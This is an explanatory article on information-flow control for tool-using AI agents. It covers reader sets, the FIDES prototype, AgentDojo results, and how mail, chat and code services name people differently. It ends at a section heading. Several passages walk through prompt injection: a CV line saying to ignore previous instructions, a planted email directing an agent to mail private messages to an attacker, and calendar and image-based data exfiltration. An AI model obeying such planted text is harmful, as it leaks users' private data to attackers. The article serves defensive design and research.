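# Stating who may read a piece of data when an AI agent's tools name people differently

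## Background: agents, tools and permission to read

A reader set is a list of the people and programs that may read a piece of data. An AI agent that works across someone's mail, chats, shared files and code repositories can keep a reader set with every value it picks up. Before the agent sends a value anywhere, the software around it can compare the set with whoever would see the value. Much of the difficulty of using reader sets in agents arises because different tools name the same person differently. A mail service identifies people by email address, a chat service by an internal ID and a code host by a login, and nothing makes these names match.

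### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own turns text into more text. An agent is a program that connects a model to tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file or posting a message. The program gives the model the user's request and a description of each tool. The model then outputs either a reply to the user or a tool call, a structured request that contains the tool's name and its arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself, so ordinary code in the program can block a call before it runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) explains that the program executes the call or declines to, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, and repeats this until the model produces a final answer.

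*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the tool invocation as its basic unit of security analysis, and its definition covers reads as well as writes. This is the right choice for confidentiality, because a later call can send out text that a harmless-looking read brought in.

Many AI applications now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol whose current version dates from July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the AI application, which holds the full conversation and enforces security policies. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet. A client is a component inside the host that talks to exactly one server. The MCP documentation gives the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example of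 a host. It creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, a service for developers, and another when it connects to a server for local files. The host combines the tools from all its servers into one registry for the model. A tool call can be short, as in a sample that Google published for the July version, where the tool is `search` and the only argument is the query "otters".

The same specification says that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. This isolation is sensible, but it means that neither the mail server nor the chat server can compare an email's recipients with a chat channel's members. Only the host handles both reader sets, so the host (or something it trusts) has to compare them, using lists written by unrelated services.

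Agents with several tools are no longer unusual. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits and more than 950 servers in the directory for its Claude assistant. Downloads are a loose measure of use.

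### Prompt injection

Agents read text written by strangers, some of whom put instructions in it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model's output follows that line, the candidate has carried out a prompt injection. Security researchers call this form indirect because the attacker writes text that the AI system later processes, without interacting with the system directly. A database can keep commands apart from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

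When an agent has tools, the same trick can send private data to an attacker. Costa and colleagues give a case in which a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. An attacker has sent an email to the user's mailbox, telling the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to the attacker's address. When the agent reads the messages with its mail tool, the attacker's text enters the conversation with the rest. The model may then output a call to send somebody's private message to the attacker. The mail service delivers the message because the request is valid and comes from a valid account, so the attacker gets it without breaking into any system.

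How often such attacks work depends heavily on the model and the test. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in files, terminal output and other material that command-line agents encounter while working. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Several of those models are small or old, so the average is a poor guide to the strongest current systems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%, though the attackers could see the full conversation, which a real attacker usually cannot. Newer models do better. The Decoder reported that, on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who were allowed 15 attempts succeeded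 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. It also reported that attackers failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios.

Small rates are still a problem for confidential data, because an attacker can easily send another email. If attempts were independent (they are not quite), a 0.5% chance per attempt would grow to about 39% over a hundred attempts. Data can also leak without an attacker. Costa and colleagues point out that a model can misread the user's intentions, or make an unnecessary call, even when all of its input is trustworthy. David C recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model, meaning ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further and treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Under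 that approach, a better model reduces how often the safeguards have to intervene but does not replace them.

### Access control and information-flow control

The most familiar safeguard is access control, which determines whether an account may open a file or use a tool. It comes after authentication, which establishes whose account is making the request. Both worked properly in the planted-email case. The agent read the mailbox and sent mail on behalf of a user who may do both.

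Information-flow control governs how data is used after access is granted. It attaches metadata called a label to each value to specify how the value may be used, and carries the label along as programs copy and combine values. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likens access control to a gate that opens or stays shut, and information-flow control to governing the data that has passed through. Denning observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that most access-control mechanisms govern immediate access to an object without accounting for the paths along which its contents can then travel.

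The gap may be tolerable for an agent with one tool. A file-sharing service that controls who can open a salary spreadsheet also controls who can open copies made inside the service. If the agent also has a chat tool, it can read the spreadsheet and post its figures in a chat. Each service records a permitted action, but neither can detect that data moved between them. With five tools, data can move in twenty such directions, from each tool to any of the other four.

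Removing permissions that an agent doesn't need is good practice, but removing enough to prevent every harmful combination would also take away permissions it does need. People want an assistant that can both read their mail and write to their colleagues. An agent limited to one of the two would be safer but much less useful.

### Denning's lattice

Denning gave each stored item a label, which she called a security class. She wrote A → B to mean that information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B for the class of anything computed from an item of class A and an item of class B. In the simplest example, the classes are ordered from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret. Information may flow to a higher class but not to a lower one, and a text that draws on a confidential file and a secret file is secret.

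She then showed that a few consistency requirements force the classes into a lattice, a structure in which some classes may have no order between them but any two have a lowest class at or above both. The relation has to be transitive, because if a program may copy *a* into *b* and *b* into *c*, forbidding a direct copy from *a* into *c* would achieve nothing. The combined class A ⊕ B, which later writers usually call the join, has to be the lowest class that both inputs can flow into. Under these rules, a sequence of steps is secure if each step is secure, so a host that checks each tool call on its own doesn't need to predict the agent's plan.

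"Every step" has to include steps that reveal information without copying it. Denning separated explicit flows, where a program copies data, from implicit flows, where its behavior reveals something about the data. If an agent posts "all clear" in a channel only when a certain email is absent, people in the channel learn something about the mailbox even though the agent copied nothing from it.

The classes need not be ranked in a single order. Denning's second example labels records with sets drawn from medical, financial and criminal. Medical information may flow only into places marked medical, and a mixture of medical and financial information only into places that carry both marks. Reader sets use the same construction with the order reversed, since adding readers makes a value *less* restricted. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a note. Its contents may flow into a document that only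 Ana and Ben may read, but the document's contents may not flow into the note. The join of two reader sets is their intersection, so if the agent merges the note with one that Ben, Chloe and Dev may read, only Ben and Chloe may read the result. Costa and colleagues use this lattice in FIDES, Microsoft's research prototype of an agent with information-flow control.

### The check, and the names in it

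Software uses strings to refer to people such as Ana and Ben. A *principal* is anyone or anything that can hold a permission, such as Ana, the finance team, a bot that posts build results, or the service account under which a backup program runs. An *identifier* is the string by which one system names a principal, such as Ana's email address or her user ID in a chat service. A *namespace* is the set of identifiers that one system issues and can interpret. An identifier has a definite meaning only within its namespace, just as "room 204" picks out one room only within a particular hotel. MCP tool names are likewise unique only within a server's namespace, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`.

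A value's reader set is compared with the *audience* of a tool call, which is the set of principals who would in fact see the value if the call went ahead. For an email, the audience is roughly the people on the address lines. For other tools it is harder to identify. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack, since fixed, in which a calendar invitation carried a hidden instruction for Google's Gemini assistant. When the user asked an innocent question about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of private meetings into a new calendar event. In many company calendars the attacker could see that event, and was therefore part of the audience even though Gemini sent no message to anybody. Web requests have audiences too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts a case in which an assistant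 loaded an invisible image from an address containing the user's data, which delivered the data to whoever ran the image server.

The basic rule is that a value may go out only if everyone who would see it may read it. With R for the value's reader set and A for the call's audience,

A ⊆ R,

that is, audience ⊆ reader set: every member of A is also a member of R. Suppose R = {Ana, Ben, Chloe}. A message to Ben has A = {Ben} and passes. A post in a channel where Ben and Dev are members has A = {Ben, Dev} and fails on account of Dev alone. The planted email asks for A = {attacker} and fails as well, whatever the model's output contains and however persuasive the injected text was.

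Costa and colleagues claim only that this rule limits where the data can go. It does not prevent an injection, and a hijacked agent could still delete files or send Ben a confusing message made of things he may read anyway. The rule also blocks some sharing that the user wants, such as sending Dev a figure from the note. That requires a declassification, a deliberate release to someone outside the reader set.

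All of this assumes that A and R contain the same kind of names. One of the example tasks in Costa and colleagues' paper is to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to someone as a Slack message. The mail tool can supply a reader set of email addresses. The chat tool can supply an audience of chat IDs. With invented identifiers, the same two colleagues might look like this:

| Principal | Mail | Chat | Code hosting |
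|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ana@firm.example | U4417 | ana-codes |
| Ben | ben@firm.example | U9032 | bmr81 |

Suppose Ana and Ben both received the emails, and Ana asks the agent to forward them to Ben in a direct chat. Then R = {ana@firm.example, ben@firm.example} and A = {U4417, U9032}. The two sets refer to the same people but have no strings in common, so the check fails and Ben can't see emails that are already in his inbox. A matching string would be weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same person, because the login `ben` on the code host may belong to a stranger. The mail and chat servers may have no record that U9032 and ben@firm.example are the same person, and the rule A ⊆ R cannot supply one.

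## How an agent computes and checks reader sets

FIDES, the Microsoft prototype, applies the rule A ⊆ R inside a running agent. Costa and colleagues built it by adding labels to the standard agent loop. Tools return data with labels attached, and ordinary code joins those labels as the data passes through the model. Before each tool call, the same code compares the labels with a policy, so the model never decides what is confidential.

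### Labels on tool results

Tools usually return structured data, such as a list of emails, each with a sender, a subject and a body. FIDES adds a metadata field that can hold a label for any part of that structure, and the label covers everything beneath that part. A tool can label the whole list, each email, or the subject and body of an email separately. Finer labels take more work, but they keep one private email from restricting who may read the rest of the list.

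Each label consists of a reader set, which covers confidentiality, and an integrity marking of trusted or untrusted, which shows whether an attacker could have tampered with the value. A stranger's email is untrusted even if the whole company may read it, while a payroll record can be both trusted and confidential. The user's request and the developer's instructions are labeled trusted and public by default. This default doesn't protect a password that a user pastes into a request, though the developer can choose a different label.

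When the agent combines two values, FIDES joins both halves of their labels. A single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Reader sets join by intersection as before, so {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} give {B, C}.

### Why fewer readers means a higher label

In any lattice, x ⊑ y (read "x is at or below y") holds exactly when the join of x and y is y itself. For two reader sets S and T the join is S ∩ T, so

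S ⊑ T exactly when S ∩ T = T, that is, when T ⊆ S.

The set {A, B, C} therefore lies below {B, C}. The lowest label is the set of all users, which means the value is public. The highest is the empty set, which means nobody may read the value.

Costa and colleagues state their confidentiality policy with ⊑, which is easy to misread as ⊆. For reader sets, the two symbols point in opposite directions. A programmer who confused them would allow a value to be sent whenever the audience included all its permitted readers. A value that only Ana and Ben may read could then go to Ana, Ben and an attacker, but not to Ben alone.

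Intersection also compares names, so a mismatch between namespaces can produce a wrong reader set before the agent tries to send anything. Suppose Ana's agent reads an email with the reader set {ana@firm.example, ben@firm.example} and then a chat message with the reader set {U4417, U9032}. Both sets name the same two people, but they share no strings, so their intersection is empty and the agent isn't allowed to send anyone a summary of the two messages. Ana would still see the summary in the agent's reply, because FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless and doesn't check them.

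### Passing labels through the model

It is hard to tell which words of a model's output depend on which words of its input, so FIDES cautiously treats every part of the output as influenced by every part of the input. The model's response gets the join of the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions in the query. A tool result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. If an agent searches a calendar for a phrase from a confidential email, the search results inherit the email's restrictions as well as the calendar's.

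Suppose Ana asks her agent to read two emails about a product launch and send Ben a summary. Chloe wrote one of them to Ana and Ben, and Dev wrote the other to the same two people. In the simplest version of the loop, the labels develop like this:

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | trusted, everyone | trusted, everyone |
| Chloe's email | untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Chloe} | untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Chloe} |
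| Dev's email | untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Dev} | untrusted, {Ana, Ben} |
| Call to send Ben the summary | untrusted, {Ana, Ben} | untrusted, {Ana, Ben} |

The conversation's label can only become more restrictive. After the third row, the agent isn't allowed to send Chloe even a sentence from her own email, because the program has no way to check whether something of Dev's is mixed in. Long conversations tend to end up with very few permitted readers. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, by Siddiqui and others, which finds the messages that influence a response and regenerates the response from those alone. FIDES could support that method but doesn't use it.

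### The two policies

FIDES has two basic policies for tool calls, named trusted action and permitted flow in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

*Trusted action* lets a call run only if the decision to make it is based on trusted data. It is meant for consequential calls, such as paying a bill or deleting a file. *Permitted flow* applies the rule A ⊆ R to any call that sends data out.

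In Ana's case the call passes permitted flow, since Ben is in {Ana, Ben}. It fails trusted action, since text from two emails has influenced the model by then. Whether it runs depends on how the developer combines the policies:

- If a tool needs both, injected text can neither trigger the call nor choose what leaks.
- Permitted flow alone lets injected text trigger a call, but the data can go only to people who may read it anyway.
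- Trusted action alone lets data go to someone outside its reader set, provided that no untrusted text influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues treat such a release as intentional. The technical name is robust declassification.

In their experiments, the experimenters let most sending tools satisfy either of the two policies, so an email, a chat message or a new calendar event could go out if it satisfied either permitted flow or trusted action. A message that contained an untrusted link failed permitted flow, because links can carry data out. Only one tool, which adds participants to an existing calendar event, had to satisfy both policies. The experimenters required only trusted action for sharing a file, inviting someone to Slack or adding a user to a channel, so the checks on those calls didn't use reader sets.

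The either-or rule is a reasonable way to let people share things on purpose. However, reader sets have no effect until untrusted text has reached the model. Before then, the agent may send anything to anyone, and a wrong or empty reader set would go unnoticed.

### Hiding data from the model

If every email makes the conversation untrusted, an agent that reads mail soon can't do much else. FIDES avoids some of this by keeping data away from the main model. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, the program stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to a later tool call, and the program then fills in the contents and their original label.

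With this change, Ana's two emails stay in variables and the conversation remains trusted. The main model outputs a request to summarize the variables, and the program passes the request to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The summary goes into a new variable labeled untrusted, {Ana, Ben}. The main model then outputs a call to send that variable to Ben. This call passes both policies, because no text from the emails influenced the decision to send and Ben may read the contents. A malicious email could still make the summary wrong or empty.

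Some tasks require the main model to know what an email contains. For example, an agent may need to create a calendar event only if someone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can have the isolated model answer yes or no and let the main model see that answer. One bit is too little to carry an injected instruction, so a policy may let it through despite its label. The limit also reduces how much secret information each answer can reveal, but twenty such answers together can distinguish about a million possibilities.

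The experiments used a simpler version that put no limits on the isolated model's answers and hid data only when the integrity label required it. A trusted but confidential record would have gone straight into the conversation and narrowed the conversation's reader set.

### What explicit secrecy guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove that the checks can enforce explicit secrecy, which they define for two classes of data, public and secret. Let *g* be the combined effect on the stored data of the steps the agent took. For any two possible starting states, d₁ and d₂, that contain the same public data but may differ in their secrets, explicit secrecy requires that g(d₁) and g(d₂) also contain the same public data. An outsider who sees only the public data then learns nothing about the secrets from what those steps wrote.

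One can apply this to reader sets by considering one outsider at a time. For Dev, a value is "public" if its reader set contains Dev and secret otherwise. This fits the join, S ∩ T, because Dev is in it exactly when Dev is in both S and T.

The definition of explicit secrecy holds the steps fixed, so it leaves out Denning's implicit flows, in which the choice of steps reveals something. For example, if an agent loads a restaurant's booking page only when Ana's private calendar shows a free evening, loading the page reveals that she is free. Explicit secrecy also permits leaks through timing or the length of network messages.

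A stronger property, non-interference, would rule out leaks through the agent's choice of steps. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because, after calling any tool that may read secrets, the agent could hardly call a tool that writes something public. An office assistant would be hard to run that way, and earlier systems for tracking data on phones and in browsers made the same compromise.

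The proof also takes the labels as given. If a tool reports the wrong readers, the program enforces the wrong reader set perfectly.

### The AgentDojo experiments

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated tools while some of the data contains planted attacks. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Costa and colleagues used the 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, where each injection task describes an attacker's goal. The tasks are divided among four environments (workspace, travel, banking and Slack), and they paired each user task with every injection task from the same environment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that code then checks the environment's state, for instance whether an email was sent, so the score doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

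AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues wrote wrapper functions that attach them as the tools read data. They inferred an email's readers from the addresses of its sender and recipients. They acknowledge that the email may have been shared more widely, for example if a recipient forwarded it. In that case the inferred set is too small, and the check may block a message to someone who already has the email.

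The integrity labels were based on the attacks being tested. If any injection task targeted a field, such as the body of an email, that field was marked as untrusted everywhere. This gives a clean test of the enforcement code, but nobody who deploys an agent has a list of the fields that attackers will use.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the plain agent loop, 21 against FIDES, and 20 against a simpler defense in which the model discards tools it won't need before starting. Hiding data, as FIDES does, was therefore no better than trimming the list of tools when calls weren't checked. With the policy checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful injections against any design they tested.

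AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and excluded them. In some, the scoring code counted a call that the policy had blocked. In others, the attacker's goal broke no policy, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. Sometimes the injected text only changed the agent's wording, for example by making it praise a particular hotel. The reported zero therefore means that no attack violated the policies, but attackers could still achieve some more modest goals.

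The checks also stopped legitimate work. These are the percentages of user tasks that agents completed without any attack, using OpenAI's o1 model:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Plain loop with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES with checks completed about 16 percentage points more of the tasks than the plain loop with checks. With GPT-4o, the gain was about 8 points. Many of the remaining failures in banking are intended, because the tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which trusted action forbids. Both models date from 2024. A newer one would probably make better use of the variables, but it still could not complete the tasks that the policy rules out.

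### What the benchmark leaves untested

None of the AgentDojo tasks that Costa and colleagues describe compares a reader set from one namespace with an audience from another. AgentDojo divides its tasks into environments, which makes such a comparison unlikely. UK Government BEIS's *AgentDojo* page lists an email client, a calendar and cloud storage under workspace, and messaging, web browsing and file handling under Slack. The experiments also never combined attacks and tasks from different environments. The results show that the checks work when names already match, but not what happens when names differ.

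Costa and colleagues used addresses as reader names for emails, but in a Slack task they reproduce, the agent adds a user to a channel by the name "Alice". A test that moved data from the mailbox to that channel would first have needed a record of which address belongs to Alice.

Costa and colleagues use their example of forwarding three emails to Slack only to discuss integrity, that is, whether untrusted text influenced the decision to send. They don't discuss whether the recipient in this example may read the emails.

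Under the either-or rule, a mismatch could also be hard to spot in testing. Permitted flow would fail for every message from mail to chat, but a call based on trusted data would still go through because it satisfies trusted action. The agent would work when a developer tried simple requests, then start failing when the main model had to read an email before deciding what to send.

### Counting human approvals

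A blocked call need not end the task, because the program can ask the user to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers should count these interruptions. Many commercial agents already ask before they do anything consequential, so a policy check that settles some cases automatically saves the user work. They propose two measures. The first is the total number of human interventions over all the tasks that an agent completes. The second is the completion rate with at most *k* interventions per task:

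TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k interventions) / (all tasks).

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes by itself. Both measures assume that the user approves every request, which is plausible for a completed task when no attack is under way.

Prudentia is an agent based on FIDES whose model receives information about the labels and policies. Tool descriptions state which policy applies, and the model has to write out a plan before it opens a variable, which is meant to keep it from opening variables unnecessarily. The enforcement code is the same as in FIDES, so a bad plan can waste the user's time but can't weaken the check.

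Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of untrusted data, which means declaring it trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks, each of which needs a consequential tool call. If the agent opened the email without an endorsement, the conversation would become untrusted and the user would have to approve all ten calls, whereas endorsing the email first takes only one interaction. When no consequential call will follow, the agent can open the email without asking.

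On AgentDojo, with the results averaged over five runs, the two agents compare as follows:

| Model | Interventions, FIDES | Interventions, Prudentia | TCR@0, FIDES | TCR@0, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |

Prudentia's result with GPT-5 is impressive. It needed seven interventions over the whole benchmark, which people might accept, while a plain loop that asks about every consequential call needed 52. Its overall completion rate was about the same as that of FIDES (80.0% against 78.9%). With GPT-4o, however, Prudentia did worse on both measures in the table. Its extra instructions seem to help only models that can plan around them. Part of the gap in interventions comes from how they are counted, since an agent that completes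 fewer tasks has fewer interventions to count, and FIDES completed 56.3% with GPT-4o against Prudentia's 61.4%.

With o4-mini, Prudentia used about 32,400 input tokens (the word fragments that models process) on an average workspace task, compared with about 9,800 for FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce the number, and the model service could reuse earlier processing for most of the tokens.

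On WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. The tasks were posting a comment or upvoting a post, and the only policy in force was trusted action, so the test involved no reader sets even though it included a code host.

Declassification is the confidentiality counterpart of endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users declassify data permanently, but decided against it. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve each call. This seems right to me as a default for reader sets. An email that contains no attack will still contain none an hour later, but a salary figure that Ana is willing to send to Dev may be wrong to send to the next recipient.

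People tire of approving calls if the program asks when it doesn't need to. An agent that can't match chat IDs to email addresses might ask Ana to approve every chat message that contains data from an email, even when the recipients already received that email. Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead people to approve without thinking. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* proposes that prompts show what data would be shared more broadly and with whom. Such a prompt would not help Ana much if it named the new reader as U9032.

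### Designs with other kinds of label

Some related systems keep lists of readers, and others use a few fixed levels. CaMeL runs a program written by a model and tracks the values in it, recording each value's origin and the principals who may receive it (Girrens and Wang, 2026, *SPA*). Girrens and Wang point out that such records can express finer rules than levels can, but that the protection then depends on somebody writing a correct policy for each tool.

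In SPA, the deployer defines two sets of levels, one for confidentiality and one for integrity. The model writes a complete plan, and a checker works out the labels for the whole plan before any tool runs. Unlike FIDES, SPA also covers information that leaks through the choice of steps. If a plan posts a message only when a confidential value meets some condition, the message inherits that value's confidentiality, even if the message's text is fixed. Results that the agent saves for later requests keep their labels.

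Each tool in SPA has a maximum confidentiality level for its inputs. The levels don't name people, so SPA doesn't need to match names across tools, but the check can't distinguish an email to Ben from an email to a stranger if both go through the same tool. On AgentDojo, the checks reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to zero in 949 attack runs, and reduced the task completion rate in runs without attacks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute the lost tasks mainly to the integrity rules, so these figures are weak evidence of how much tracking confidentiality reduces task completion.

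The developer release of FIDES also has simpler labels than the research prototype. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, with content marked public or private. Microsoft's documentation describes the feature as experimental and adds a third label, user-identity. You can't tell from a "private" label whether Ben may read something.

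Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, combine fixed levels with lists of people. Their system, FlowSeal, has three levels: one for the sensitive records of the person it protects, one for the agent's working memory and one for outside destinations. Each sensitive record also comes with a list of principals who may receive it. A summary of two records requires authorization for both, which gives the same result as intersecting their reader sets. (Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model. That is a mistake, since the FIDES check runs in ordinary code.)

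FlowSeal lists principals as trusted or untrusted and treats everyone else as unknown. It allows messages to trusted principals and blocks messages to untrusted ones. For unknown principals, a separate language model compares the message with the protected records and decides whether it reveals anything from them, so the guarantee holds only if that model makes no mistake. If the untrusted list contains a person's email address but not their chat ID, a chat message to that person goes to the model instead of being blocked outright.

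## What mail, chat, file-sharing and code-hosting tools say about who can read

To check that A ⊆ R, the host has to get two lists of principals from the tools. Each service's application programming interface (API) is the set of requests it accepts from other programs. An app sends those requests with an access token, a credential that lets it act for a user or for itself. The token has scopes that each permit certain kinds of request, so two apps with different scopes can receive different details about the same colleague, even when they work for the same person.

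| Tool | What identifies a person | What expresses "can read" | What an ordinary user's token can reveal about other readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Address | Nothing explicit, only who got a copy | Sender and visible recipients, but not blind copies or list members |
| Slack | User ID plus workspace ID | Membership of a channel, or of the workspace if the channel is public | Members' IDs, and their addresses with an extra scope |
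| Google Drive | Email address or opaque permission ID | Permissions for a user, group, domain or anyone | The full list only if the user can share the file |
| GitHub | Login or durable user ID | Public visibility or collaborator access | Collaborators only if the user can write to the repository |
| Microsoft Teams | Directory object ID | Membership of a team or channel | Members, if the app has permission to list them |

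### Email

An email has a sender and recipients but no list of permitted readers. The host can treat the sender's and recipients' addresses as the reader set, as Costa and colleagues did in their experiments. This works for a short message between colleagues but less well with blind copies (Bcc), because mail software removes Bcc addresses from the copies that other recipients get, while the sender's own copy usually keeps them. If Ana writes to Ben with a blind copy to Chloe, Ana's agent can compute the reader set {Ana, Ben, Chloe}, but Ben's agent gets {Ana, Ben} for the same text.

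A mailing list delivers mail to many readers through one address, which looks just like a person's. A message to project@lists.example may reach three people or three thousand, and the list server often shows the membership only to the list's owner.

Whether two spellings of an address reach the same mailbox also depends on the provider. Gmail ignores dots before the @ sign, so a.na@gmail.com and ana@gmail.com reach the same mailbox. At another provider, two addresses that differ by a dot may belong to different people, so a host that strips dots from every address to handle Gmail could mistake two people for one. The name displayed beside an address is much weaker evidence of identity than the address itself, because the sender chooses it and anyone can open an account and send mail as "Ana".

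### Slack

Slack is a workplace chat service, and each workspace holds one organization's or team's channels and members. A user ID, such as the example U123ABC456 in Slack's *User object*, is unique only within its workspace, so Slack tells developers to store it with the workspace's ID. Some users in large organizations have both a local ID and an organization-wide one. Requests usually accept either ID, but a plain set comparison would count them as two people. Slack also warns developers not to identify anyone by display name, since that can change at any time.

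The host can find the audience of a post by requesting the channel's members. Slack's *conversations.members method* returns only user IDs, so the host then has to look up each profile. The profile includes an email address only if the app has Slack's *users:read.email scope* as well as the general scope for reading users. An agent without the email scope can list everyone in a channel but may be unable to match any of them to a mailbox.

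By default, Slack returns the member list in pages of up to 100 IDs. It warns that a page can contain fewer IDs than the limit even when more members remain. A host that stops too early gets an incomplete audience and might approve a post because the one unauthorized member was on the next page.

Even a complete member list can leave out people who can read a channel's messages, now or later. Any full member of a workspace can read a public channel without joining it, so the host would do better to count the whole workspace as the audience. People who join a private channel later can usually read its history.

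Outsiders get access either as guests or through Slack Connect, a feature that joins channels across organizations. A guest, such as a contractor, can see only the channels they have been invited to. Salesforce's *Explore Access and Security Controls*, a training page from Slack's parent company, explains that the inviting company manages guest accounts. Employers manage the accounts of people who come through Slack Connect. A Slack Connect channel can link up to 250 organizations. One workspace may set the channel to private while another sets it to public, so a partner's whole workspace may be able to read what Ana posts in a channel that looks small and private to her.

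Outside members are also the hardest to identify. By default, Slack shows other organizations only a member's name and photo. A fuller setting adds details such as job title and local time, but no email address. Slack's documentation is also inconsistent about how to tell that someone is an outsider. The user object has a field called `is_external`, but according to the Slack Connect guide, no single field is enough and developers must work it out from two others. Since Slack also warns that fields may be absent, a host shouldn't take a missing `is_external` as evidence that someone is a colleague. Slack tells developers to ask for confirmation before an app shares sensitive internal data with an outside partner, which is sensible but requires the app to recognize the partner.

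### Google Drive

Google Drive comes closest to a ready-made reader set. Every file has a list of permissions, and Google's *REST Resource* defines four types of grantee: user, group, domain and anyone. A user or group permission has an email address. A domain permission has a domain name, such as thecompany.com, and covers the people in that organization. An "anyone" permission needs no name.

By default, a request for permissions returns only a few fields, including an opaque ID, the type and the role. The host has to ask for the email address explicitly. It also has to check the type, because finance@example.com could belong to a person or to a group of forty.

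Google's six roles, from owner down to reader, all normally let someone read the file. However, a permission can be limited to a particular view of an item. Google's *Roles and permissions* gives the example of a person with the reader role for a folder's metadata, who can see the folder's description but not its contents. A host that counted everyone with the reader role would include this person by mistake. Permissions can also expire. Because Google passes a folder's permissions down to everything inside it, moving a file can change who may read it even if nobody edits the file's own settings.

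Only users who can share a file can get the full list of its permissions, according to Google's client library for Drive, so people who can only view the file don't get it. Files in shared drives belong to the drive and not to individuals. Google leaves permissions out of these files' metadata because the lists can be very long, and developers have to request them separately. A file with no permissions in its metadata may therefore have hundreds of readers.

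### GitHub

GitHub identifies people by logins such as `octocat`, but it also gives each account a durable user ID because logins can change. After a rename, somebody else can usually register the old login, so a reader set stored as logins could come to include a stranger. Storing the durable ID avoids this.

Neither identifier can be reliably matched to an email address. According to actions-cool's *Add an email address for the authenticated user*, a copy of GitHub's API text, the email field in another user's profile is null unless that user has made an address public. GitHub also lets one account hold several addresses, and the public one may be a personal address that isn't in an employer's records.

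Everyone can read a public repository. For a private one, the relevant list is the collaborators, and GitHub's *REST API endpoints for collaborators* counts more people than the word suggests. If an organization owns the repository, the list includes:

- the organization's owners
- members whom someone has added directly
- members who get access through a team or one of its subteams
- members who get access through the organization's default permissions
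- outside collaborators.

In the edition of GitHub that companies run themselves, a user needs write, maintain or admin rights to see a repository's list of collaborators. GitHub's public site also requires write access. Somebody with read-only access can therefore open every file in a private repository but cannot find out who else can. Even checking whether one particular person is a collaborator requires push access, the right to upload changes.

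A repository's visibility doesn't always determine who can read an item on GitHub. GitHub's MCP server labels its results, and the documentation on pkg.go.dev, a site for Go language packages, explains how it chooses the labels. Only people with push access can see draft releases, even in a public repository, and only people with a security role can see security alerts. Anyone who has the URL can read a secret gist, which is a snippet of text or code outside any repository.

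These labels contain only the word "public" or "private" and an integrity marking. The client is supposed to look up who can read a private repository just before data leaves. If it uses the token of a user with read-only access, GitHub's rule on collaborator lists blocks the lookup.

### Microsoft Teams

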